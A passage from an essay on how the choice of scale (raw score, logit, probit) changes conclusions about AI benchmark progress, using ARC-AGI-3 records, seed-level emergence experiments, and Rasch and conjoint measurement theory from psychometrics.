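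The distribution itself changed abruptly in one case. Two-layer models never learned to handle the longer sums, while some three-layer models did. The objection about coarse spacing can't be tested further here, because a model can't have a number of layers between two and three. However, most three-layer runs still failed, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size and looked for a jump would usually overestimate the minimum size needed.

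To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, randomly reinitialized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. The loss on MMLU answers also formed two clusters, while the ordinary training loss formed one. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25% or more on the same mixture.

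Guessing would score 25%, so this split mainly separates models that learned to answer with one of the listed letters from models that didn't. Scores on a continuous metric can therefore still form two clusters, but the split is little evidence of how well the models know the exam subjects. The copies also shared most of their pretrained parameters, so they weren't fully independent runs.

The seed experiments are the hardest to dismiss because they compare models of the same size at the end of training, so the spacing of sizes or checkpoints can't produce the clusters. A smoother internal measure might explain why some runs succeed, but there would still be runs that succeed and runs that fail.

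### Whether large models behave the same way

The objection about small models is stronger, because none of the models in the experiments on single runs and seeds had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were simple or artificial. These experiments show that sudden changes can occur under continuous metrics, but they don't show how many of the jumps reported for large models had the same cause.

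Some evidence suggests that splits between seeds are less common in ordinary language models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of training runs by van der Wal and colleagues, in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. Larger models also succeeded more reliably in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Baherwani and colleagues. This pattern may not hold for tasks at the limit of what a large model can learn, and testing that would require training many large models from scratch.

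Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts should include both the chance that a run succeeds and the score it will reach if it does. Estimating the chance of success takes many runs. If three out of ten small models learn a task, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. If 60 out of 200 do, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%.

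## One benchmark's trend over time in raw, logit and probit units

Claims about the pace of AI progress usually rest on a chart of the best score on a benchmark over time, which is simpler than the charts in the previous sections. The choice of scale matters just as much for these charts. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the monthly pace of progress between spring and late summer 2026 tripled in raw score, rose by a fifth in probits and fell by a tenth in logits.

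ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched on 25 March (ARC Prize, 2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models at release, with 0.50% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It ran all three tests itself, on 55 unpublished games.

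In logits, the three scores are −5.29, −0.84 and 0.52. The score rose by 4.45 in the first period, which lasted 121 days (3.98 months), and by 1.36 in the second, which lasted 41 days (1.35 months). The pace was therefore 1.12 logits a month in the first period and 1.01 in the second. The same calculation on five scales gives these results:

| Scale | Monthly gain, March to July | Monthly gain, July to September | Second ÷ first |
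|---|---|---|---|
| Log error rate | 0.09 | 0.47 | 5.2 |
| Raw score (percentage points) | 7.5 | 24.2 | 3.2 |
| Double-log | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Probit | 0.52 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| Logit | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.9 |

The first period was 2.95 times as long as the second, so the pace was steady only if the first gain was also 2.95 times as large. The first gain, from 0.50% to 30.16%, was slightly smaller than the second in raw score, 2.4 times as large in probits and 3.3 times as large in logits. The trend depends on the unit because each unit gives that first gain a different weight.

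### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, but an ARC-AGI-3 score is not an accuracy. Each game has several levels, and ARC Prize scores a completed level by comparing the number of actions the model took, *a*, with the median number taken by the people who completed it, *h*:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (This version of the formula comes from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the text of the paper gives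 the maximum as 115%.)

Two different kinds of model can therefore get the same score. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. So does a model that plays a quarter of the games at human efficiency and fails every level of the rest. Both scores have a logit of −1.10, but the corresponding odds of 1 to 3 don't describe the first model's chance of finishing a level, which is 100%.

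The scoring rule caps scores at 100%, which causes a different problem at the top of the scale. Suppose a model finishes every level and halves its number of actions twice, from four times the human median to twice the median and then to the median itself. Its score rises from 6.25% to 25% to 100%. In logits, the first halving adds 1.6 and the second adds infinity, although nothing special happens at the human median. A model can keep improving past that point. ARC Prize found that Astra, when run with software suited to it, needed 52% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline.

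At very low scores, the logit depends on a few easy levels. In the paper's example of a game with five levels, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the game's score. A model that finished only the first level of four games, at human efficiency, would score 0.48% overall, almost exactly Opus 4.6's score. Finishing one more or one fewer of these levels would change the model's logit by 0.2 to 0.3. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that random play sometimes solves it.

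The logit still has some justification. ARC Prize unexpectedly found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, most levels score near zero or near one, and the total is close to a weighted share of levels completed. The logit of that total then resembles the log odds of success, but only loosely, because a model must pass the first four levels before it can attempt the fifth.

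### Dates, settings and missing points

Even if the logit were the right scale, we couldn't tell from these three scores whether progress slowed, because the answer depends on how the first score is dated. It is dated 25 March, when the benchmark appeared, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. The release date is better for measuring when models became able to do something. Using any day in February lowers the first rate to between 0.78 and 0.93 logits a month, below the later rate of 1.01, so progress appears to speed up instead of slowing down.

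The models also ran at different reasoning-effort settings. ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 at maximum effort but had time to test Opus 5 only at "high". Astra scored 62.7% at maximum and 54.8% at "high", though the two companies' labels may not be equivalent. With 54.8% instead of 62.7%, progress slows in probits as well.

| Change to the data | Raw score | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
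| Opus 4.6 dated to mid-February | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Astra at "high" effort | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| First score of 0.8% instead of 0.5% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Each figure is the second pace divided by the first. Raw score shows acceleration in every row, while probit and logit show acceleration in some rows and deceleration in others. The last row matters because scoring changes of this size happen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the foundation replaced the second-best human with the median human as its baseline and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the net effect at about half a percentage point, which is negligible compared with Opus 5's score but as large as the entire March score.

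Leaving out intermediate models has a greater effect than any of these changes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5% on 1 June. With this score included, the pace in logits was 0.50 a month until June, 1.92 from June to late July, and 1.01 after that. In probits, the pace was 0.18, 0.95 and 0.63. Progress in logits looked nearly steady without the June score because a slow spring was averaged with a very fast early summer. In raw score, the pace still rose in each period, from 0.4 points a month to 16 and then 24.

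Along with the June result, ARC Prize changed the prompt it gives every model. It had noticed that GPT and Gemini models were replying with only actions, which left no written reasoning to carry into the next turn. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the March scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. The problem seems to have affected Claude models less.

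Larger differences come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with it at "high" effort, compared with 54.8% with the Standard harness. The difference is 6.7 logits, more than the 5.8 logits between the March and September records.

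Mixing scores from the two harnesses can produce almost any trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI had already published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling a low score adds roughly ln 3, or 1.1 logits, about a month of progress at the average pace.

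Sampling error alone could hide a change of a tenth. With 55 games, each scored between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average near 30% or 60% can be as high as 6 points, or nearly 0.3 logits. If the errors for Opus 5 and Astra were independent, the later pace of 1.01 would have a standard error of up to 0.3. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models played the same games.

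### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about a trend are true on every scale. Let *s*(*t*) be the best score at time *t*, and let *g* be any monotone transform.

Transforming the scores preserves their order, because *g* is strictly increasing. It also preserves the dates on which two developers' scores cross, because their transformed scores are equal exactly when their raw scores are. Khatri and colleagues plotted pass rates and found that some reinforcement-learning methods that look better with little compute fall behind with more. In logits, each pair of curves would cross at the same number of GPU-hours.

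The transform also leaves horizontal distances unchanged. A developer reaches a score *c* on the date *t* that solves *s*(*t*) = *c*, and the equation *g*(*s*(*t*)) = *g*(*c*) has the same solution. If one developer reached 30% in July and another in November, the lag is four months on any scale. The same is true if the horizontal axis is compute, so "this method needs a third of the compute to reach 50%" doesn't depend on the transform.

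Changing units doesn't preserve the vertical gap between two curves. Suppose a leader's logit rises by 1 each month and a follower traces the same curve three months later. The gap is always 3 logits, but in raw score it is 4.5 percentage points when the leader is at 4.7%, 64 when the leader is at 82%, and 4.5 again when the leader is at 99.8%. In raw scores, the follower appears to fall far behind and then catch up, though it stays three months behind throughout.

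Acceleration doesn't survive either. By the chain rule, the acceleration of the transformed score is

*g*′(*s*) × *s*″ + *g*″(*s*) × (*s*′)²,

where one prime marks a first derivative and two mark a second. The first term has the same sign as the acceleration of the raw score, since *g*′ is positive. The second term depends on how the transform bends, and it can outweigh the first. For the logit, *g*″ is negative below 50% and positive above it, so taking logits makes a trend look less accelerated in the lower half of the range and more accelerated in the upper half.

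Any strictly increasing, continuous trend becomes a straight line under some monotone transform. Each score on such a trend belongs to exactly one date, so a transform *g* can replace the score with that date. Then *g*(*s*(*t*)) = *t*, which is a straight line. For the three ARC-AGI-3 records, *g* relabels 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7% as 0, 3.98 and 5.32 months. Squaring these labels would make the same progress appear to accelerate, and taking their square roots would make it appear to slow down. If someone chose a scale because it makes the trend straight, the straight line is therefore not evidence of steady progress.

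It is harder to straighten two trends at once. If one transform gives *g*(*s*₁(*t*)) = *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* and *g*(*s*₂(*t*)) = *a*₂ + *b*₂*t*, then

*s*₂(*t*) = *s*₁((*a*₂ − *a*₁ + *b*₂*t*) / *b*₁),

so the second trend must be a copy of the first, moved along the time axis and stretched or compressed. Most pairs of trends aren't related this way, and finding that a pair is related would be informative.

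Comparing speeds is safe only over the same range of scores. If one developer took a year to go from 10% to 50% and another took four months, the second was faster on every scale. But saying that a single trend sped up means comparing different ranges. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 took 121 days to go from 0.50% to 30.16% and 41 days to go from there to 62.7%. Those times are the same on every scale, but the second stretch was faster progress only if the two increases were of similar size, which depends on the scale.

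All of this applies to transforms of the final score. Transforming values before they are averaged is different, and can reverse the order of two models. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize squares the efficiency on each level because an unsquared ratio would give half credit to a model that takes twice as many actions as a person. Suppose one model finishes every level with twice the human number of actions, and another plays 30% of the games at human efficiency and fails the rest. The first model scores 25% and the second 30% with squaring, compared with 50% and 30% without it.

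### Scores plotted against compute

The best reason to expect a straight line in logits comes from studies that plot scores against compute instead of dates, including the two 2024 papers that Fogelson and colleagues cite to support their S-curve argument. Owen fitted a logistic curve to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores as a function of training compute. Ruan and colleagues converted scores on many benchmarks to logits, extracted the main pattern of variation the benchmarks shared, and found that it correlated with log compute. If the logit rises linearly with log compute, and compute grows by the same factor every year, the logit also rises linearly with time.

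This reasoning probably doesn't apply to ARC-AGI-3. The fits describe earlier models, which differed mainly in how much pretraining they had received. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that more pretraining did little for scores on the first benchmark in the series, and that real progress began when models learned to reason at length before answering. The fits also require training compute rather than dates, and developers of leading models seldom disclose how much compute they used.

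Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison of the two scales, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted the same scores with both a straight line in log compute (a log-linear law) and a logistic curve (a log-sigmoid law). The models came from two training runs from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on mathematics problems alone and the other on mathematics and coding problems. Over the first 200 training steps, both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores on average.

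The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The mixed run levelled off, and the log-sigmoid law better predicted its average score and its results on several benchmarks, while the log-linear law's predictions were too high. So neither scale was better in general, and the first 200 steps gave little sign of which would predict each run better. Predictions for coding and planning tasks were less reliable than those for mathematics.

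Both laws could fit the early data because, between 35% and 65%, an ordinary logistic curve stays within about 0.2 percentage points of the straight line joining its ends. No benchmark is precise enough to detect that difference. The two diverge at higher accuracies. If a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 35% to 65%, the next tenfold increase takes it to 95% on the straight line and 86% on the logistic curve. Another takes it to an impossible 125% on the straight line and 96% on the logistic curve.

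### Log-likelihood as a long-run unit

Log-likelihood on a fixed body of text would avoid some of these difficulties. It doesn't stay at a floor while weak models improve, and its only ceiling is set by how unpredictable the text is. Its unit also has a definite meaning, because a model that predicts text better can compress it into fewer bits. A fall of 0.1 bits per byte saves the same amount of storage whether the model started out good or bad.

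Even so, a drop of 0.1 bits per byte doesn't necessarily represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues note that loss has an information-theoretic meaning but doesn't directly describe performance on a real task. They also note that analysts often take the logarithm of loss, and choosing between loss and its logarithm brings back the problem of scale. If the avoidable loss falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 in successive years, yearly progress halves when measured by the loss itself but stays constant when measured by its logarithm.

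A long series would also be hard to build. Tokenizers differ, so the series would have to use loss per byte, which requires the probability the model gives to every token of the chosen text. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return the model's own output, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens, and don't let users score a text of their choice. The text would also have to stay the same for years, and the longer it is in use, the more likely it is to end up in training data.

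Later training, in which developers reward good answers to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, can make the model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of a correct answer also depends on that reasoning, so an evaluator would have to average over many samples of it.

A game has no single correct text to score, because many sequences of actions can complete the same level. The closest substitute is the logarithm of the model's chance of completing the level, which an evaluator can estimate only by having the model play repeatedly. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the single run in which Astra scored 62.7%. At that price, 100 attempts at every game would cost $2.6 million and would still fail to detect most success rates below one in a hundred.

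## When equal score differences mean equal ability differences

To tell whether progress on ARC-AGI-3 sped up in 2026, we need to know whether going from 0.50% to 30% takes a bigger gain in ability than going from 30% to 63%. That requires a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether test scores can provide one. Some believe that logits do, under conditions that researchers can check. Some of these checks are easier to run on language models than on people.

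### Ordinal and interval scales

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies them by how much we can change the numbers without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers show only the order, so any monotone transform of them works just as well. On an interval scale, equal differences between the numbers also mean equal differences in the quantity measured. Only the unit and the zero can be changed, using *x*′ = *ax* + *b* with a positive *a*. Temperature is the standard example. The steps from 10 to 20°C and from 20 to 30°C are equal, and in Fahrenheit both are 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

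| Statement | Ordinal scale | Interval scale |
|---|---|---|
| B is more able than A | Allowed | Allowed |
| B is the median of these five models | Allowed | Allowed |
| The gain from A to B was twice the gain from C to D | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Average ability rose more in one group than in another | Not allowed | Allowed |
| B is twice as able as A | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Stevens allowed averages on ordinal scales because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

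To call a scale an interval scale, we need a way to check that two intervals are equal. For temperature, scientists used equal expansions in volume. Raw accuracy has an obvious unit, because ten percentage points on a test always represent the same number of correct answers. But *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009), a paper on judging schools by their pupils' progress, points out that this count measures only performance on that test. When questions differ in difficulty, ten more correct answers may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

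### The case for logits

The argument for logits starts from a model of test answers that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It has one number for each test-taker's ability and one for each question's difficulty:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

Suppose two language models have abilities of 3 and 1. On a question of difficulty 0, they succeed 95% and 73% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points. On a question of difficulty 2, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, a gap of 46 points. In logits the gap is 2 on both questions, and would be 2 on any other, because the difficulty cancels when we subtract one model's log odds from the other's.

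That property doesn't yet show that a gap of 2 means the same amount of ability everywhere. The missing step comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It uses one factor, here question difficulty, to measure intervals in the other, here model ability. Suppose that model B does exactly as well on a hard question as model A does on an easy one, and that model D does exactly as well on the same hard question as model C does on the same easy one. Then the step from A to B equals the step from C to D, because each offsets the same increase in difficulty. This comparison doesn't require logits, only checking that success rates are equal.

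If comparisons of this kind all agree, and some technical conditions hold, abilities and difficulties both lie on interval scales. In general, some monotone transform must turn every success rate into the sum of a number for the test-taker and a number for the question. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) explained that the Rasch model is a special case of this. Its transform is the logit.

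Real data can contradict this. Here are invented success rates for three models on three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 70% | 90% |

No transform can make this table additive, even though every model scores lowest on question 1 and highest on question 3, and model 3 is best on every question. Model 1 does better on question 2 than model 2 does on question 1 (30% against 20%), so in an additive table the gap between models 1 and 2 would be smaller than the gap between questions 1 and 2. Model 2 does better on question 3 than model 3 does on question 2 (80% against 70%), so the gap between models 2 and 3 would also be smaller than the gap between questions 2 and 3. Together, these inequalities imply that model 1 should do better on question 3 than model 3 does on question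 1, but it does worse (40% against 60%). Measurement theorists call this check double cancellation.

Perline and colleagues ran this check on two datasets, after grouping people by total score. One was an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish recruits, which Rasch had used as an example of a good fit. The other was a set of nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a history of drug use. They counted only comparisons that could fail even when rows and columns were in perfect order. Of these, 11% failed in the recruits' data and 24% in the prisoners' data. An earlier study of loudness had found failure rates of 0.2% to 2.6%.

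Some of these failures must be noise, because a few of the score groups contained fewer than 20 people. Perline and colleagues had no way to calculate how many failures to expect by chance. They also used a computer program to search for the monotone transform that came closest to making each table additive. The resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher with those from the Rasch model. The logit was therefore close to the best available transform, even for the prisoners' data, which no monotone transform fitted well.

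### Lord's objection

Frederic Lord, one of the founders of modern test theory, thought the choice of ability scale was arbitrary. If we replace every ability with some increasing function of it, and change the formula that predicts success to undo the replacement, the predictions stay the same.

Exponentiation is the simplest example. Let *B* be e^ability and *D* be e^difficulty. The Rasch model then becomes

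*p* = *B* / (*B* + *D*).

Models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in logits have *B* values of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The two steps are equal in logits, but in *B* the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. Both formulas give every answer the same probability, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. Even *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement*, which supports the model, describes switching between the two forms as trivial, since one gives odds and the other log odds.

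In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) examined six sets of test data in which harder questions separated strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than easy questions did. This gave him a practical reason to change the ability scale, and he found that a suitable transformation removed the pattern. Ballou reproduces one such transformation, a cubic in the original ability. It makes the step from 1 to 2 on the original scale 2.9 times as large as the step from −2 to −1. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

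A related objection is that the right transform might be the probit, which differs from the logit mainly in the tails. Suppose two models succeed on 50% and 88% of attempts at one question, and the weaker model succeeds on 98.2% of attempts at an easier one. The stronger model should fail the easier question on 0.25% of attempts if the gap between the models is constant in logits, but on 0.05% if it is constant in probits. That is two or three failures per 1,000 attempts compared with about one per 2,000, and few tests of people come close to measuring such a small difference.

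The psychologist Joel Michell's more basic complaint is that psychologists assume abilities are quantities without first testing whether they have quantitative structure. This can easily happen. In the prisoners' data, the Rasch model's overall fit looked excellent, but a more specific test found that the difficulty of six of the nine items changed with the level of ability.

Michell has also pointed out the paradox that a more precise test can give us less information about the scale. The distances in the Rasch model come from the randomness of answers. If each test-taker always got a given question right or always got it wrong, the results could show the order of people and questions but not the distances between them. The same thing happens with a language model if the software always picks the most probable token.

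### How defenders of the Rasch model reply

Ballou accepts Lord's mathematics but not the conclusion that ability scales are merely ordinal. The conjoint argument uses both the order of the test-takers and the fact that the same change of question offsets the step from A to B and the step from C to D. Lord's transformed scale predicts the same answers but gives those two steps unequal numbers. If we want steps offset by the same change of question to get equal numbers, we can change only the scale's unit or zero.

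Wright (1988), in *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation*, makes a similar argument by looking for an equivalent of laying rods end to end. Suppose a strong model has log odds of 2 on a question and a weak model has log odds of 0. If we pair the question with a harder one, on which the strong model has log odds of −2, and keep only the attempts in which it gets both right or both wrong, its odds multiply to 1. These are the weak model's odds on the original question, so adding the second question has cancelled a known difference in ability.

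This gives logits a clear meaning, but other scales would also work. We could record the exponential of each length, for example, and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end. We use ordinary lengths because addition is simpler, and logits have the same advantage if the Rasch model holds.

A 2008 exchange moved towards a compromise on the complaint about testing. Andrew Kyngdon had argued that the Rasch model doesn't represent any real relation between people and questions. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting the model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but maintains that in principle it could.

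Other defenders treat the model as a standard that a test has to meet. According to *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Rasch measurement is designed to construct interval scales. Test makers plot how success on each question rises with ability, and discard questions whose curves cross those of the others. This is reasonable when the goal is to build a measuring instrument. But Ballou points out that the surviving questions are a selected sample, so their good fit is weak evidence of how people would do on questions in general. Benchmark makers seldom select questions this way, so there is no particular reason to expect their benchmarks to fit the model.

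Crossing curves don't always rule out an interval scale. In the model that Truong and colleagues used, the log odds of a correct answer are *d* × (ability − difficulty), and *d* varies between questions. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, with *d* equal to 1 for the first and 2 for the second. A model of ability −1 is less likely to answer the second question correctly than the first (12% against 27%), while a model of ability 1 is more likely to (88% against 73%). The gap between the models is 2 logits on the first question and 4 on the second. However, *d* cancels when we divide one gap by another on the same question, so the ratio of two gaps is the same on every question, which is all an interval scale requires. Ballou describes an extension of conjoint measurement that covers this case, with stricter conditions.

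The most persuasive part of Ballou's paper is a parable about a firm that knows only how much each worker produces on each machine. A measurement theorist finds that the data are additive after a monotone transform, and assigns every worker a productivity on an interval scale. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output is the share of time the worker is attentive multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. If three workers are attentive 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, the gaps between them are 25 and 50 points on the engineer's scale but equal on the theorist's, because each worker is twice as attentive as the last. Both scales are valid, so the firm has to decide which property it wants to measure.

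The Rasch model implies, perhaps surprisingly, that raising success on a question from 10% to 90% always takes the same gain in ability, 4.4 logits, whether the question is simple addition or algebra. Ballou showed 108 colleagues and students two sets of seven mathematics questions, one very easy and one hard. He asked whether a pupil would have to learn more mathematics to go from two correct answers to seven on the easy set or on the hard set. Only 15 said the amounts were equal, as the model implies. Another 47 chose the hard set, 13 chose the easy set, and 33 said there was no way to tell. The survey was informal, and respondents may have been thinking of study time, but that is a sensible way to interpret an amount of learning.

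### Averages over many questions

Even if the Rasch model held for every question, the logit of a benchmark score wouldn't be an interval measure of ability. The model applies to the chance of success on one question, while a benchmark score is an average over questions of different difficulty.

Take a benchmark with two questions, one of difficulty −2 and one of difficulty 2, and raise ability in equal steps.

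| Ability | Easy question | Hard question | Average | Logit of average | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 0 | |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 2.74 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 4.68 | 1.95 |

Ability rises by 2 each time, but the logit of the average rises by 1.05, then 1.69, then 1.95. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up on a logit plot. It seems to slow down when the average is below 50%.

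A short calculation shows when this matters. If *P* is the average success rate, the logit of *P* rises with ability at a rate of

1 − (variance of success rates across questions) / (*P*(1 − *P*)).

If all questions are equally hard, the variance is zero and the logit rises by 1 for every unit of ability. At an ability of 0 in the table, the variance is 0.145 and *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25, so the logit rises by only 0.42 per unit of ability. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the more the logit of the average understates a gain in ability, and the size of the understatement varies with ability.

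In an extreme case, raw accuracy is the better scale. Suppose a benchmark has many questions whose difficulties are spread evenly from −10 to 10. As ability rises from 0 to 3 to 6, accuracy rises from 50% to 65% to 80%, in equal steps because each unit of ability lets a model answer the same number of additional questions. The logits of these accuracies rise by 0.62 and then 0.76. The argument for logits, applied properly to this benchmark, therefore supports using raw accuracy, except near the ends of the difficulty range.

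Truong and colleagues avoid the problem by working with individual questions. Epoch AI's composite index instead applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark a single difficulty.

### Conclusions that changed with the scale

In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus showed that many interactions found in memory research, in which one factor changes the effect of another, depended on the measurement scale. Whether a hint helps strong AI models more than weak ones can depend on the scale in the same way. Suppose a hint raises a weak model's success rate from 10% to 20% and a strong model's from 50% to 69%. In percentage points, the hint helps the strong model nearly twice as much. In logits, it helps both by about 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, it helps the weak model more, because only the weak model's score doubled.

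Loftus called such interactions removable because some monotone transform removes them. No monotone transform can remove an interaction in which the hint raises the weak model's score but lowers the strong model's, because it would have to turn a fall into a rise while leaving the other rise in place.

This matters more in schools, where some authorities judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. On a 1981 reading test built with a Rasch-type model, the average pupil gained 91 points between first and second grade but only 5 between eleventh and twelfth. In mathematics computation, the corresponding gains were 186 points and zero. Ballou suspects that the scale compresses differences in ability at the top, although older pupils may really learn much less.

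He tested how much this could matter with the mathematics scores of 98,760 pupils. A gently curved quadratic transformation was enough to make the median pupil's gain the same in every grade. He then compared how much pupils at different levels had to gain to keep their place in the ranking. From second to third grade, staying at the 90th percentile took 0.95 times the gain needed to stay at the 10th on the original scale, and 7.9 times on the new one. From seventh to eighth grade, the ratios were 1.13 on the original scale and 2.35 on the new one. A teacher with strong pupils could look average on one scale and outstanding on the other. Equal gains in every grade are an assumption, as are the shrinking gains on the original scale.

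Test-score gaps between groups are equally sensitive to the choice of transform. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) looked for the monotone transforms of American reading scores that made the gap between Black and white children grow as little or as much as possible. The table shows their results for one of two tests, in standard deviations.

| Scale | Kindergarten | First grade | Second grade | Third grade |
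|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Smallest growth | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Largest growth | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Best prediction from an earlier test | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The same answers are consistent with a gap that more than doubles and with one that nearly disappears. The second and third rows use extreme scales, close to step functions, that shrink most differences between children to almost zero. The last row is harder to dismiss because Bond and Lang chose its scale to make kindergarten scores correlate as closely as possible with a vocabulary test taken before age four, and the gap still shrank. But about 18% of third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so the kindergarten data couldn't determine the top of the scale.

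On the other test, the gap grew on every scale tried, by 0.05 to 0.64 standard deviations. The direction of the trend was therefore fairly secure on this test but completely undetermined on the first, and only a search over scales revealed that difference. Analysts of AI benchmarks could run the same kind of search before claiming that a gap between two groups of developers has widened.

### Evidence that would support an interval claim

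Language models make some of these tests much easier. Perline and colleagues wrote that we could measure a person's chance of success on a question directly if we could ask it repeatedly and get independent answers, which is impossible because people remember. A language model doesn't remember its earlier attempts if each one starts afresh. Truong and colleagues collected up to 2,500 answers per question from 12 models on 120 questions. With 2,500 answers, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 1 percentage point.

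With such data, a researcher could check whether the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. The researcher could then run the double cancellation test on every set of three models and three questions, counting only failures too large to be noise. A model trained heavily on code will probably answer more programming questions correctly than another model of similar general ability, so the structure is more likely to hold within one subject than across a broad benchmark.

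A strong common factor in the scores does not show that equal differences in that factor are equal differences in ability. Kearns found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appears to be a proxy for model size, which would explain why the scores rise together.

The next check is to compare the distance between two models on different questions. If the models are 1.5 logits apart on easy questions and 0.7 apart on hard ones, the logit isn't a common unit for those questions. If the ratio between two gains is the same on easy and hard questions, the comparison of those gains no longer depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Repeated attempts could also distinguish logits from probits when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. In the earlier example, 10,000 attempts at the easier question would produce about 25 failures if the gap is constant in logits and about 5 if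 it is constant in probits.

These comparisons work only for models close enough in ability to have middling success rates on the same questions. GPT-3 and a leading model of 2026 have few such questions in common, so comparing them requires a chain of intermediate models and overlapping question sets, much as test makers place second-graders and ninth-graders on one scale. Each link can add error, and the structure has to hold along the whole chain.

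Passing all these tests would establish equal intervals in the sense of conjoint measurement. Someone who cares about a different property, like the engineer in the factory, needs evidence from outside the test. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, rescaled scores by the amount of schooling that children with those scores went on to complete. The gap between Black and white children grew rapidly across grades on the uncorrected scale, but was large and roughly constant after they corrected for measurement error.

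Tying scores to an outside measure gives equal score differences a practical meaning, but the measure itself can require a choice of scale. Bond and Lang note that tying test scores to adult wages produces a different scale from tying them to the logarithm of wages. The same choice would arise if a developer rated language models by the value of the work they complete. If three successive models completed work worth $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 a day, the second gain would be twice the first in dollars but equal to it in log dollars.

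## Composite indices that join benchmarks through an S-curve

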